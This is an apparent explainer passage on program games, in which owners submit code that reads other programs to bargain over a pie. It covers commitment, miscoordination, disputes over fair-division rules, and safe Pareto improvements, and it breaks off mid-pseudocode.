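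If neither owner can tell which text the other will submit, both may randomise. Owner 1 is indifferent between the texts when owner 2 submits A 30% of the time, since A then gives owner 1 an expected payoff of 0.7 × 0.3 and B gives 0.3 × 0.7, which are equal. By symmetry, owner 1 submits B 30% of the time. The texts then match in only 42% of cases, and each owner's expected payoff is 0.21.

Owners who randomised between the plain demands 0.7 and 0.3 would do better. They would fail to agree about 33% of the time and each get 0.3 on average. The difference arises when both owners choose the modest option. Two plain demands of 0.3 fit within the pie, but if owner 1 submits B and owner 2 submits A, the programs treat the different texts as a breach and demand everything. In this example, comparing texts makes breakdown more frequent.

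### A program that gives way

An owner could avoid clashes by submitting a program that works out what the other program will demand and asks for the rest. It never causes a breakdown with a program that makes a fixed demand, but it gets only 0.3 against "demand 0.7" and 0.01 against "demand 0.99". An owner who expects to face a program that asks for the rest should therefore demand nearly everything.

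Two programs that each demand whatever share the other leaves have no well-defined outcome, because they either run each other forever or allow every exact split. Kalai and colleagues describe a worse case in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one player commits to matching the other's action and the other commits to doing the opposite. No pair of actions satisfies both commitments. The same happens when two players dividing a pie can demand only 0.3 or 0.7 of it, and one player's program demands what the other leaves while the other's copies its opponent's demand.

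Random stopping, which Oesterheld used for programs that simulate each other, makes the outcome well defined. Suppose that each program demands 0.5 with probability 0.1, and otherwise runs the other program and demands whatever it leaves. The innermost run demands 0.5, so every run above it does too, and two such programs always split the pie evenly. But they are easy to exploit, because a program that always demands 0.99 against one of them succeeds 90% of the time and averages 0.891.

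The result also depends on both owners choosing the same starting demand, and they can disagree about that just as they can about the split. If each program starts from 0.7 for its own owner, it ends up demanding 0.7 when its chain of simulations stops in its own code and 0.3 when the chain stops in the other program's. The two programs run separate chains, so both end up demanding 0.7 about 28% of the time.

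### Guessing which program the other owner will submit

Whether an owner should insist depends on how likely the other program is to give way. Suppose owner 1 thinks that owner 2's program gives way to a demand of 0.8 with probability p and otherwise insists on one half. "Demand 0.5" then earns 0.5 either way, while "demand 0.8" earns 0.8p on average. Demanding 0.8 is better when

0.8p > 0.5, or p > 0.625.

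Suppose owner 1 believes with probability p = 0.7 that owner 2 will submit a program that gives way to a demand of 0.8. Owner 1 then expects 0.56 from demanding 0.8, which is more than the 0.5 from demanding half. If owner 2 has the same belief about owner 1, both submit "demand 0.8" and both get nothing. If the program would give way to any demand, "demand 0.99" is better than "demand 0.5" once p exceeds about 0.505.

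A program that can read code might seem able to avoid this gamble. Owner 1 could submit a testing program:

```
run the other program, with the text "demand 0.8" as its input
IF it demands at most 0.2 THEN demand 0.8
ELSE demand 0.5
```

This program earns 0.8 against a program that always gives way and 0.5 against "demand 0.5", so with p = 0.7, owner 1 now expects 0.71. Two testing programs split the pie evenly, because each finds that the other responds to "demand 0.8" by demanding 0.5. They are also in equilibrium, since neither ever demands less than half, so the optimistic case is right for these opponents.

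The test fails if the other program treats the testing program differently from "demand 0.8". Suppose owner 2 submits a conditional program:

```
IF the other program's text = "demand 0.8" THEN demand 0.2
ELSE demand 0.5
```

The conditional program gives way only to the exact text "demand 0.8" and demands 0.5 against any other text, so no other text can earn more than 0.5 against it. The testing program finds that the conditional program gives way to "demand 0.8" and demands 0.8 itself, but its own text is different, so the conditional program demands 0.5 and both owners get nothing. If owner 1 expects the conditional program with probability p and "demand 0.5" otherwise, "demand 0.8" is the best program whenever p exceeds 0.625. Adding a line that let owner 1's program back down would change its text, and the conditional program would no longer give way.

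Owner 2 could reasonably submit the conditional program, which gets 0.2 instead of nothing against an opponent that insists on 0.8, and half against an opponent that asks for half. But owner 2 might equally expect owner 1 to submit the conditional program. If each owner expects this of the other, both submit "demand 0.8" and get nothing.

DiGiovanni and colleagues analyse failures of this kind with the concept of subjective equilibrium, which they take from the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Each player i has a belief βᵢ, which is a probability distribution over the programs that the other player j might submit. A pair of programs and a pair of beliefs form a subjective equilibrium if each player's program maximises its expected payoff given its own belief:

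pᵢ maximises E[ Uᵢ(pᵢ, pⱼ) ], where pⱼ is drawn from βᵢ.

Unlike a Nash equilibrium, a subjective equilibrium allows these beliefs to be wrong, so the concept covers many more outcomes.

In one example, the Scheduling Game, two people have their AI assistants find a time to meet. They meet only if both assistants name the same slot.

| What the assistants name | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
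| Both name slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both name slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both name slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They name different slots | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 prefers slot 1, player 2 prefers slot 2, and both would rather meet at slot 3 than not at all. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will probably submit this program: "choose slot 1 if the other program's text is 'always slot 1', and otherwise choose slot 2". Player 1's best reply is then "always slot 1", which earns 3. Player 2 has the corresponding belief about player 1 and so submits "always slot 2". The programs choose different slots, and both players get 0.

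Even a moderate belief can make insisting on slot 1 the best choice. Suppose player 1 assigns probability q to the conditional program and the remaining probability to "always slot 2". "Always slot 1" then earns 3q on average, and "always slot 2" earns exactly 1. No other program does better than the better of these two, so insisting is best when q exceeds one third.

These beliefs don't require either player to think the other is foolish. "Always slot 1" is the best reply to player 2's conditional program. That program is a best reply for a player 2 who is unsure whether player 1 will insist or give in, because it earns the most possible against either. Giving in is a best reply to "always slot 2", which is a best reply to player 1's own conditional program. So even players who reason carefully about each other's reasoning can end up with incompatible programs. The example doesn't show that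 breakdown is likely, because DiGiovanni and colleagues choose the beliefs to produce it.

When the owners are dividing the pie, however, bargaining can break down even if both owners' beliefs are accurate. Suppose each owner submits "demand 0.8" with probability 0.6 and the conditional program with probability 0.4. Against this mix, "demand 0.8" earns 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, the conditional program earns 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.32, and no other program earns more. These mixed strategies are therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the program game. Both owners know the exact odds, but in 36% of cases both programs demand 0.8 and the owners get nothing.

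### Commitment before programs

Economists described this kind of failure long before anyone studied program games. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) considers the range of outcomes that both parties prefer to no deal. At every outcome in that range, at least one party would have accepted less, and the other party knows it. Schelling argues that a party can gain by giving up its ability to concede.

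In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, so he would refuse that price. If the seller can see the bet, and would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, the buyer gets the house for $16,000. The seller could get around the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from it, but the rules of a program game don't allow such a release.

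Schelling then imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. If the parties hear each other immediately, whoever makes the first offer wins. If they bargain by letter, an offer binds the sender once it is signed, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. Two letters may cross, and then "both are bound to incompatible positions".

A program game resembles this exchange of letters. Schelling also describes bargaining agents whose instructions the opponent can see and the principal can no longer change, much like a submitted program. In his account, the tactic works because the opponent learns about the commitment in time to adapt to it. In a program game, the other program reads the commitment in time, but its owner learns about it too late to change the program.

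In the law of accidents, the person with the "last clear chance" is the one who could still have prevented the collision after the other no longer could. A bargainer who commits to a demand leaves that chance to the opponent. When both owners simultaneously submit programs that insist on their demands, each owner relies on the other to give way, but neither program contains an instruction to do so.

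Later models confirmed that this can happen between players who reason well. *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) repeatedly eliminates choices that are worse than some alternative whatever the other player does. If attempts to commit never fail, three outcomes remain. In two of them, one player gets the entire surplus, and in the third, conflict is likely. If each attempt succeeds only with probability q, a single outcome remains, in which conflict occurs with probability q², or 25% when q is 0.5 and 81% when q is 0.9. Within this range, more reliable commitment makes conflict more common. Program games assume completely reliable commitment, although their rules differ from this model's in other ways.

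Vincent Crawford's 1982 model gives another reason for breakdown. Players whose demands clash can still back down, but a player who does so loses an amount that only that player knows. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reports that disagreement can occur in this model. When large losses from backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. A player may hold out because it expects the other to lose little by backing down.

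Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023) makes the cost of conceding public and lets it grow with the size of the concession. Suppose each player's cost is half of the amount by which the two demands exceed the pie. If both demand 0.6, a player who concedes gets 0.4 minus a cost of 0.1, or 0.3. If both demand 0.8, a player who concedes gets 0.2 minus a cost of 0.3, which is worse than no deal. Conceding is therefore better than no deal only when the demands are moderate. When neither player concedes, they make new demands in the next round, and in equilibrium they eventually divide the whole pie. Clashes delay agreement in this model, but two owners with incompatible programs lose the pie unless the programs contain a procedure for renegotiating.

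### Which doubts reading removes

Reading code removes the doubt in Crawford's model. A program's text shows whether it will back down and under what conditions, so nobody has to guess how much its owner would lose by backing down. Reading code also prevents bluffing. Schelling's buyer might claim that he will pay no more than $16,000, and the seller would have to judge whether he meant it. If the buyer were a program with that limit, the seller could read the limit in its code.

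The doubt in Schelling's letters remains because the other owner's program may not exist yet when an owner writes their own. The programs can read each other only after submission, when the owners can no longer change them. A program can still adapt to its opponent, as the testing program does, but its owner has to decide in advance how it will treat an opponent that insists on its preferred outcome. If the program gives way, other owners have a reason to write programs that insist, but if it doesn't, it clashes with programs already written to do so. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this problem miscoordination. It arises in the Scheduling Game even though both players know all the payoffs and can commit perfectly, so it is neither a commitment problem nor the usual kind of information problem.

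Matthew Rabin's model of conversation before a game shows how much it matters whether players know each other's strategies or must guess them. If they know the strategies exactly, apart from any randomising, each player gets at least the payoff from the efficient agreement that is worst for it. In the Scheduling Game, that payoff is 1. If the players must guess, they have no such guarantee.

The owners could try to get this knowledge by showing each other their programs before submitting them. As long as both can still make changes, neither learns what the other will finally submit. If only one can still make changes, the other gains the same advantage as an owner who submits "demand 0.99" first. This creates an incentive to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, tentatively argues that agents who care only about future consequences, and not about how their present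 options came about, will want to commit as soon as possible and may make disastrous commitments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the same possibility for AI agents. It recommends commitment as a remedy for distrust, but warns that the ability to commit also makes extortion more effective. For example, victims of ransomware have more reason to pay a hacker who can credibly promise to restore their data.

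Committing first helps only if the other side finds out before it commits. Schelling noted that a party known to be unreachable has an advantage, because no message can deter it from committing. An owner who expects the other to publish "demand 0.99" might therefore avoid reading that program and submit "demand 0.5". If both owners rush to submit without looking, they are playing the simultaneous game again, and each has probably submitted a greedy program.

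## Does agreeing on a fair-division rule settle the dispute?

Agreeing to use a fair-division rule settles the dispute only if both owners choose the same rule. A program can apply a rule to disputes its owner never foresaw, which it can't do with a fixed demand such as 0.8 of a particular pie. But different rules divide the pie differently, and an owner who gets more under one rule has the same reason to insist on it as a greedy owner has to insist on a large share.

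### Three rules on one problem

Suppose the whole pie is worth 12 to owner 1 and 9 to owner 2, and smaller slices are worth proportionally less. Owner 2, however, has no use for more than two thirds of the pie, so its payoff never exceeds 6. If the owners can throw pie away, the payoff pairs they can reach fill the region with corners (0, 0), (0, 6), (4, 6) and (12, 0). Disagreement gives (0, 0). The efficient outcomes run from (4, 6) to (12, 0) along the line

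u₂ = 9 − 0.75u₁.

The Nash rule maximises u₁ × (9 − 0.75u₁), which gives u₁ = 6. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, owner 1 must get twice as much as owner 2, because their best possible payoffs are 12 and 6. The egalitarian rule sets u₁ = u₂, which gives each owner 36/7, or about 5.14.

| Rule | Owner 1's slice | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 3/7 | 5.14, 5.14 |
| Nash | 1/2 | 6, 4.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3/5 | 7.2, 3.6 |

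Owner 1 prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and owner 2 the egalitarian one. If each owner's program demands what that owner's preferred rule would give them, owner 1's program demands 7.2 and owner 2's demands 5.14. But owner 2 can get at most 3.6 when owner 1 gets 7.2, so the demands are incompatible and both owners get nothing.

Each owner can defend its rule in good faith. Owner 1 can argue that its rule gives each owner 60% of the most that owner could hope for (7.2 and 3.6). Owner 2 can argue that its rule gives both owners the same payoff, 5.14. A supporter of the Nash rule can object that owner 1 gets more than half the pie under its rule only because of a limit that excludes splits nobody is proposing. The Nash rule ignores such limits because removing outcomes it didn't choose leaves its choice unchanged, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

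The Nash rule has a weakness too, because an owner can lose when its own prospects improve. Suppose the owners discover a new arrangement that gives them 8 and 4, and they can mix it by lottery with the old ones. For every payoff owner 1 might get, owner 2 can now get at least as much as before. Yet the outcome under the Nash rule moves from (6, 4.5) to (8, 4), so owner 2 loses. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the outcome moves from (7.2, 3.6) to (8, 4), so both owners gain.

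The egalitarian rule, unlike the other two, depends on the units used for payoffs. Measuring owner 2's payoffs in units half as large would raise owner 1's slice from 3/7 to 3/5. Equal gains make sense if the payoffs are sums of money, but if the numbers only represent each owner's own preferences, there is no common unit in which to compare them.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tabulate these properties. The Nash rule lacks only resource monotonicity, which requires that nobody be worse off when the possible outcomes improve. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lacks only independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the egalitarian rule lacks only invariance to the units of the payoffs. The table also includes the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of the payoffs. It gives owner 1 the whole pie, because each slice is worth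 more to owner 1 than to owner 2.

### The choice of a rule is another demand game

Any two programs that apply the same efficient rule are in equilibrium. As with two demands that split the plain pie exactly, the outcome is efficient, so neither owner can get more while the other's demand stays fixed. This is true of all the rules above. The next table shows what the owners get for every combination of the three main rules.

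| | Owner 2: egalitarian | Owner 2: Nash | Owner 2: Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner 1: egalitarian | 5.14, 5.14 | 5.14, 4.5 | 5.14, 3.6 |
| Owner 1: Nash | 0, 0 | 6, 4.5 | 6, 3.6 |
| Owner 1: Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 7.2, 3.6 |

This is a demand game with three permitted demands for each owner. If the owners don't randomise, the only equilibria are the three outcomes in which both use the same rule, and the owners rank these in opposite orders. In another equilibrium, owner 1 uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule with probability 3/10 and owner 2 uses it with probability 5/7, and each uses the egalitarian rule otherwise. Their programs then make incompatible demands about 9% of the time.

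The owners could also choose a rule other than these three, such as a weighted Nash rule, which maximises u₁^α × u₂^(1−α). The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how much owner 1 counts. On this pie, the rule gives owner 1 a slice of exactly α, as long as α is at least one third. Two owners who accept the weighted Nash rule but disagree about α therefore still disagree about how to divide the pie.

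A program can read the other program's code to find out which fair-division rule it applies, but each owner must still decide in advance whether their program will insist on its own rule or accept the other's.

### Bargaining over rules

Economists call this problem meta-bargaining. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza credit Eric van Damme with first modelling bargainers who have different notions of fairness. In the game that van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, analysed, each player chooses a rule, and the players then narrow the problem down until their rules agree:

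1. Each player applies its rule to the current feasible set and demands its own payoff at the outcome the rule picks.
2. The players remove every outcome that gives either of them more than it demanded.
3. They return to step 1 with the smaller set.

The players may choose only rules that meet four conditions. The rule must pick an efficient outcome, divide the pie the same way whatever units the players use, and treat the players alike when the problem looks the same to both. It must also be sensitive to risk, which in bargaining theory means that a player never does worse because its opponent becomes more averse to risk. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules meet all four conditions, but the egalitarian rule fails the one about units.

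Suppose owner 1 uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and owner 2 uses the Nash rule. In round 1, owner 1 demands 7.2 and owner 2 demands 4.5. These demands can't both be met, so they remove every outcome that gives owner 1 more than 7.2 or owner 2 more than 4.5.

In round 2, owner 1's best possible payoff falls by 40%, from 12 to 7.2, and owner 2's falls by 25%, from 6 to 4.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule therefore favours owner 1 less than before and picks (6.55, 4.09). The Nash rule still picks (6, 4.5), which is still available and still has the largest product of payoffs. Owner 1 therefore demands 6.55, and owner 2 again demands 4.5.

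In round 3, owner 1's best payoff is 6.55 and owner 2's is still 4.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (6.26, 4.30), and owner 1's demand falls again.

| Round | Owner 1 demands (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | Owner 2 demands (Nash) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.20 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 6.55 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 6.26 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 6.13 | 4.50 |

Only owner 1 makes concessions. The amount by which owner 1's demand exceeds 6 falls by slightly more than half in each round, so the demands approach the Nash outcome, (6, 4.5).

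If owner 2 uses the Nash rule, its demand stays at 4.5 as long as owner 1 demands at least 6, because the Nash rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and no cut removes (6, 4.5). Owner 1 then can't get more than 6 with any rule, so the Nash rule is a best reply to itself. Two owners who both use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule are not in equilibrium here, because owner 2 could switch to the Nash rule and raise its payoff from 3.6 to 4.5. Van Damme's theorem shows that, of the rules that meet the four conditions, only the Nash rule is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem.

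The procedure can waste part of the pie when the owners demand too little. If owner 1 uses the Nash rule and owner 2 the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, they demand 6 and 3.6, and both demands can be met. Cutting the set of possible payoffs at these demands leaves a rectangle, and every efficient rule picks its best corner, (6, 3.6). Owner 2 could have had 4.5 without any loss to owner 1. *A note on van Damme's mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1999) identifies this inefficiency and proposes a modified procedure that leads to the same conclusions.

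A more serious limitation for owner 2 is that the rules of the game exclude its favourite, the egalitarian rule. If owner 2 used that rule anyway against owner 1's Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, owner 2 would prevail completely. Owner 1 would demand 7.2, then 6.15, then 5.67, approaching 5.14, while owner 2 demanded 5.14 throughout. If owner 1 used the Nash rule instead, it would demand 6 and owner 2 would demand 5.14. Neither cut would remove the outcome the other rule chooses, so the demands would never change and the owners would never agree.

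The egalitarian rule, like the Nash rule, satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and is a best reply to itself in this procedure. The condition about units singles out the Nash rule. An owner who thinks that payoffs are comparable has no reason to accept this condition, and in a program game that owner can submit a program that applies the egalitarian rule.

Trockel (2002) removes the restriction. In his game, any number of players can choose any bargaining rule, and the Nash rule is still the one justified. This answers the complaint that van Damme excluded the main competing rule in advance. But the players still have to accept Trockel's game as the way to settle their differences.

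### Other procedures lead to other rules

Two years after van Damme's paper, Chun changed the procedure so that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule passes the same test. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) modifies Chun's procedure to reach the same result without some of its defects, which included inefficiency. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) gives another modification, under which only the egalitarian rule is an equilibrium in every problem.

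| Procedure | Rule it supports | Outcome on this pie |
|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's | Nash | 6, 4.5 |
| Chun's | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 7.2, 3.6 |
| Naeve-Steinweg's modification of Chun's | Egalitarian | 5.14, 5.14 |

These are the same three outcomes as before. If the owners know the pie they are dividing, owner 1 will propose Chun's procedure and owner 2 will propose Naeve-Steinweg's modification. Any further procedure for choosing between procedures would also lead to a split that each owner could work out in advance, so the same dispute would arise over that procedure. If the two owners' programs run different procedures, their demands clash just as plain demands do. The regress ends only if both owners accept the same procedure for some reason outside the game.

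Some procedures aim for a compromise instead of picking a winner. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, propose the Minimal Agreement Procedure, which improves the disagreement point in steps until it reaches an efficient outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that the new disagreement point at each step gives each owner the smaller of the two payoffs proposed for it.

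The proposals (7.2, 3.6) and (5.14, 5.14) then guarantee owner 1 at least 5.14 and owner 2 at least 3.6, and the owners apply their rules again to what remains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives (6.17, 4.37) and the egalitarian rule gives (6.02, 4.48). The gap between owner 1's two proposed payoffs falls from 2.06 to 0.15, and to about 0.01 after one more round. The process ends near (6.09, 4.43), which is slightly better for owner 1 than the Nash outcome.

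Run this way, the procedure rewards extreme rules. If owner 1 used the utilitarian rule, it would propose (12, 0) in every round. The disagreement point would move from (5.14, 0) to (8.08, 0) and on towards (12, 0), and owner 2, still making egalitarian proposals, would end up with almost nothing. To protect itself, owner 2 would have to restrict which rules owner 1 may use, and the owners would then have to agree on the restriction.

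Small changes in how people bargain also change which rule the outcome matches. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) models players who can revise their claims or make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. The outcome is Nash's if no revisions are allowed and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome if all are. Serrano reports that a model of alternating offers leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome when disagreement hurts the players a lot and to the Nash outcome when it hurts them little. *Bargaining via Weber’s law* (2024) reaches the Nash outcome from an assumption about how people perceive changes in their payoffs. An owner could cite any of these models in support of a rule, but which one applies depends on facts about the negotiation that the owners might also dispute.

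### Agents trained on different rules

Stastny and colleagues studied agents that learn their rules through training, in a setting where companies train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without coordinating. Each agent chooses between outcomes using a welfare function, which measures joint benefit. If the companies train their agents on inconsistent welfare functions, Stastny and colleagues call the result normative disagreement.

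Their simplest example shows that reasonable fairness rules can disagree even when there are only two sensible ways to cooperate. Two players each choose between B and S. If both choose B, they get 4 and 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. The utilitarian rule favours B because its payoffs add up to 5, compared with 4 for S. The egalitarian rule favours S. The Nash rule favours a shared coin toss between B and S, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average.

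The experiments used two learning methods. In LOLA, each agent accounts for how its own behaviour will affect what the other agent learns. In a version of tit-for-tat, an agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function, and switches to a punishing policy when it detects that the other is defecting. The researchers compared self-play, where agents trained together play each other, with cross-play, where agents trained independently play each other.

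In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated in cross-play as well as in self-play. In the repeated B-or-S game and an asymmetric Coin Game, independently trained agents did slightly worse than in self-play if they had the same welfare function, and much worse if they had different ones. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook an opponent's attempts to play fairly for defection and punished them.

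Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agents a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. When such an agent finds that its opponent follows a different welfare function, it draws another at random from its set. It punishes only when no function in its set explains the opponent's behaviour. Two such agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common, and cooperation improved even if only one agent was flexible.

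Opponents can exploit that flexibility. An agent that accepts both the utilitarian function and an inequality-averse one will end up following the inequality-averse one if its opponent accepts nothing else. An owner who expects a flexible opponent therefore has a reason to submit an inflexible agent, just as an owner who expects the other program to give way has a reason to demand 0.99. Stastny and colleagues call this a tradeoff between exploitability and robustness, which they regard as fundamental.

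These were small agents from 2021, trained on simple games, so the size of the effects is weak evidence about current systems. But the tradeoff doesn't depend on how capable the agents are. The agents also had many rounds to notice a disagreement and try again. Two programs that submit a single demand would have to notice and fix a disagreement while reading or simulating each other, and their owners would have had to write compatible procedures for doing so.

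Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* tries to keep the flexibility without rewarding greed. A player offered less than it considers fair should accept only if the other player also gets less than it would at that fair point. If you consider 12 each fair, you refuse (11, 13) but accept (10, 11), because the other player has gained nothing by holding a different view. On the four-corner pie, owner 1 would accept less than 7.2 only if owner 2 got less than 3.6, and owner 2 would accept less than 5.14 only if owner 1 also got less than 5.14. They could settle just below (5.14, 3.6), which wastes pie but is far better than nothing. Some commenters preferred to settle at exactly (5.14, 3.6), with no penalty. But then neither owner's payoff depends on its own claim, so owner 1 could declare (12, 0) fair and leave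 owner 2 with nothing, without losing anything itself. The formal version in *Cooperative Oracles* gives each player a fair set, containing the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, and picks an outcome in the overlap that can't be improved for everyone within it. The overlap is never empty if each player always has a response it considers fair, whatever the others do, and these responses vary continuously enough. In one example, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each think they deserve 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8, and each lowers the payoff it will accept for the other by 0.1 for every unit its own payoff falls short of 1.1. They end up with about 0.77 each, compared with 1 each if both had simply cooperated.

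### Has the dispute moved or shrunk?

Most of the splits that programs can sustain don't follow from any reasonable rule. Stastny and colleagues give the example of choosing between (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are efficient, but no impartial welfare function would rank (1, 11) higher. People also use only a few rules in practice. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) names the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules as the three most commonly used.

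The rules also agree in many problems. In a symmetric problem, such as the plain pie, every impartial rule recommends the same even division, if the owners can toss a shared coin where they need one. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, calls a rule standard if it is efficient, symmetric and unaffected by the units of payoff. When the feasible set is a triangle with a corner at the disagreement point, all standard rules give each player half of its best payoff. The four-corner pie would be such a triangle without the limit on what owner 2 can use. If owners 1 and 2 agreed to use only standard rules, they could disagree only about problems of other shapes. They could settle those by agreeing on one further principle, since the Nash rule is the only standard rule that satisfies independence and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only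 one that satisfies monotonicity.

In the four-corner pie, the efficient outcomes give owner 1 anything from 4 to 12. If both owners accept that each should get at least half of its best payoff, owner 1 must get at least 6 and owner 2 at least 3, so owner 1 gets between 6 and 8. This agreement removes three quarters of the original range, along with the egalitarian outcome, which owner 2 would have to give up.

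A narrower range also makes holding out less attractive. Suppose owner 1 can settle for the low end of the range or hold out for the high end. If the range runs from 4 to 11, holding out is better when the chance that owner 2 gives way is above 4/11, or 36%. If it runs from 6 to 8, the chance must be above 75%. Shared standards of fairness can therefore prevent some breakdowns even when they don't single out one rule, because an owner has to be much more confident that its opponent will give way before a greedy program is worth choosing.

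But this only works if both owners accept the standards, and an owner who expects to lose by them can reject them. Owner 2 does worse under the half-of-the-best requirement than under its own rule, and it can defend that rule as sincerely as before. Even if both owners accept the standards, many outcomes remain possible. Van Damme proved that the outcomes chosen by the rules in his game form an unbroken stretch of the efficient line. Since the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules are both in the game, every split between (6, 4.5) and (7.2, 3.6) has an admissible rule that supports it, so owner 1 can justify any payoff between 6 and 7.2.

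A more hopeful argument is that three well-known rules are easier to coordinate on than a continuous range of splits, since the rules can serve as focal points, Schelling's term for outcomes that people expect one another to choose because they stand out. But the parties can still fail to agree if they prefer different focal points. In the lottery-ticket experiments that Crawford reviews, only two divisions stood out as fair, yet some pairs reached no agreement.

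Which rule seems obvious may also depend on where the owners come from. Serrano describes two models of how a population settles on a norm for dividing surpluses when its members sometimes depart from the usual demand. In Peyton Young's model, these departures don't depend on what people were last paid, and the Nash rule is the norm that lasts. In a model by Hwang and colleagues, the departures do depend on that, and the egalitarian rule lasts instead. Two owners, one from each population, would see different rules as the obvious choice.

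The owners are most likely to agree on a rule if they choose it before they know which disputes they will face. Suppose each owner is equally likely to be in either position in the four-corner problem. The egalitarian rule then gives each an expected payoff of 5.14, the Nash rule 5.25, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule 5.4 and the utilitarian rule 6. Both owners therefore rank the rules in the same order, with the utilitarian rule first. Once they know which of them can use the whole pie, their interests are opposed again.

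Two companies that will trade with each other for years might be able to choose a rule on those terms and write it into both programs, but owners who meet once and know their positions can't. For them, a short list of respectable rules makes a clash less likely but doesn't reduce the loss if one happens. If owner 1's program demands 6.1 and owner 2's demands 4.5, both get nothing.

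## How much can programs guarantee by renegotiating a breakdown?

Programs can guarantee each owner at least what it would get by giving in completely, if both contain a step that detects a wasteful result and replaces it. The value of this guarantee depends on the dispute. Two people choosing a meeting time can make sure they meet, but the guarantee is worth nothing to two owners simply dividing a pie, since an owner who gives in completely gets none of it. The guarantee also depends on each owner being confident that the other won't punish it for adding the step.

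### Improving a game without predicting it

The idea began with delegation. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or refrain, and can send an army or only the country's leader. Sending an army is better for a country whatever the other does, so by default both commissions send one and play this game:

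| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, they go to war and each loses 3. If both sent only their leaders, competing demands would not lead to war, and each country would get 1. But if the commissions knew this, they would always demand the desert, and a country that would otherwise have taken it unopposed would get 1 instead of 2.

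The countries can avoid this by instructing both commissions to leave the army at home and to treat competing demands as if each side still lost 3 from them, for instance by paying the commissions on that basis. The commissions now face the same game as before under different labels, so they should play it the same way. If they would have gone to war, the leaders make competing demands instead and each country gets 1. Otherwise, the countries get what they would have got anyway.

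Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement because it leaves every party at least as well off as the default instructions would have, however the delegates would have played. The countries don't have to estimate the chance of war or agree on who deserves the desert. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war follows in one case out of 16. If the commissions would have played that equilibrium, the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

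The argument assumes that the delegates never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption could fail if labels matter, for example if one slot or share stands out as a focal point. Oesterheld and Conitzer exclude such cases by assuming that the context is irrelevant to the decision.

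Programs can enforce these improvements. Each country's program has the commission play the new game if the other program is analogous, and otherwise demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement arises in some program equilibrium if the delegates' default play gives each player at least its minimax payoff.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld first proposed a version of this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in 2017. An agent with a surrogate goal cares about something new and harmless, slightly more than it cares about what others might threaten. An opponent then does better to threaten the new goal, and carrying out that threat leaves the agent's original interests unharmed.

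Oesterheld later pointed out that although the improvement beats the default instructions, an owner could choose other instructions that are better for it than both. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to solve this problem by looking for changes that improve on any programs the owners might choose, so that the argument doesn't depend on a particular default.

### A program that renegotiates

In their version, owners do have beliefs about each other's programs and maximise their expected payoffs. Each owner can take whatever program it was going to submit, its default program, and put it inside a renegotiation program:

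```
IF the other program is not a renegotiation program THEN
    do what the default does against it
ELSE
    outcome = what the two defaults would do against each other
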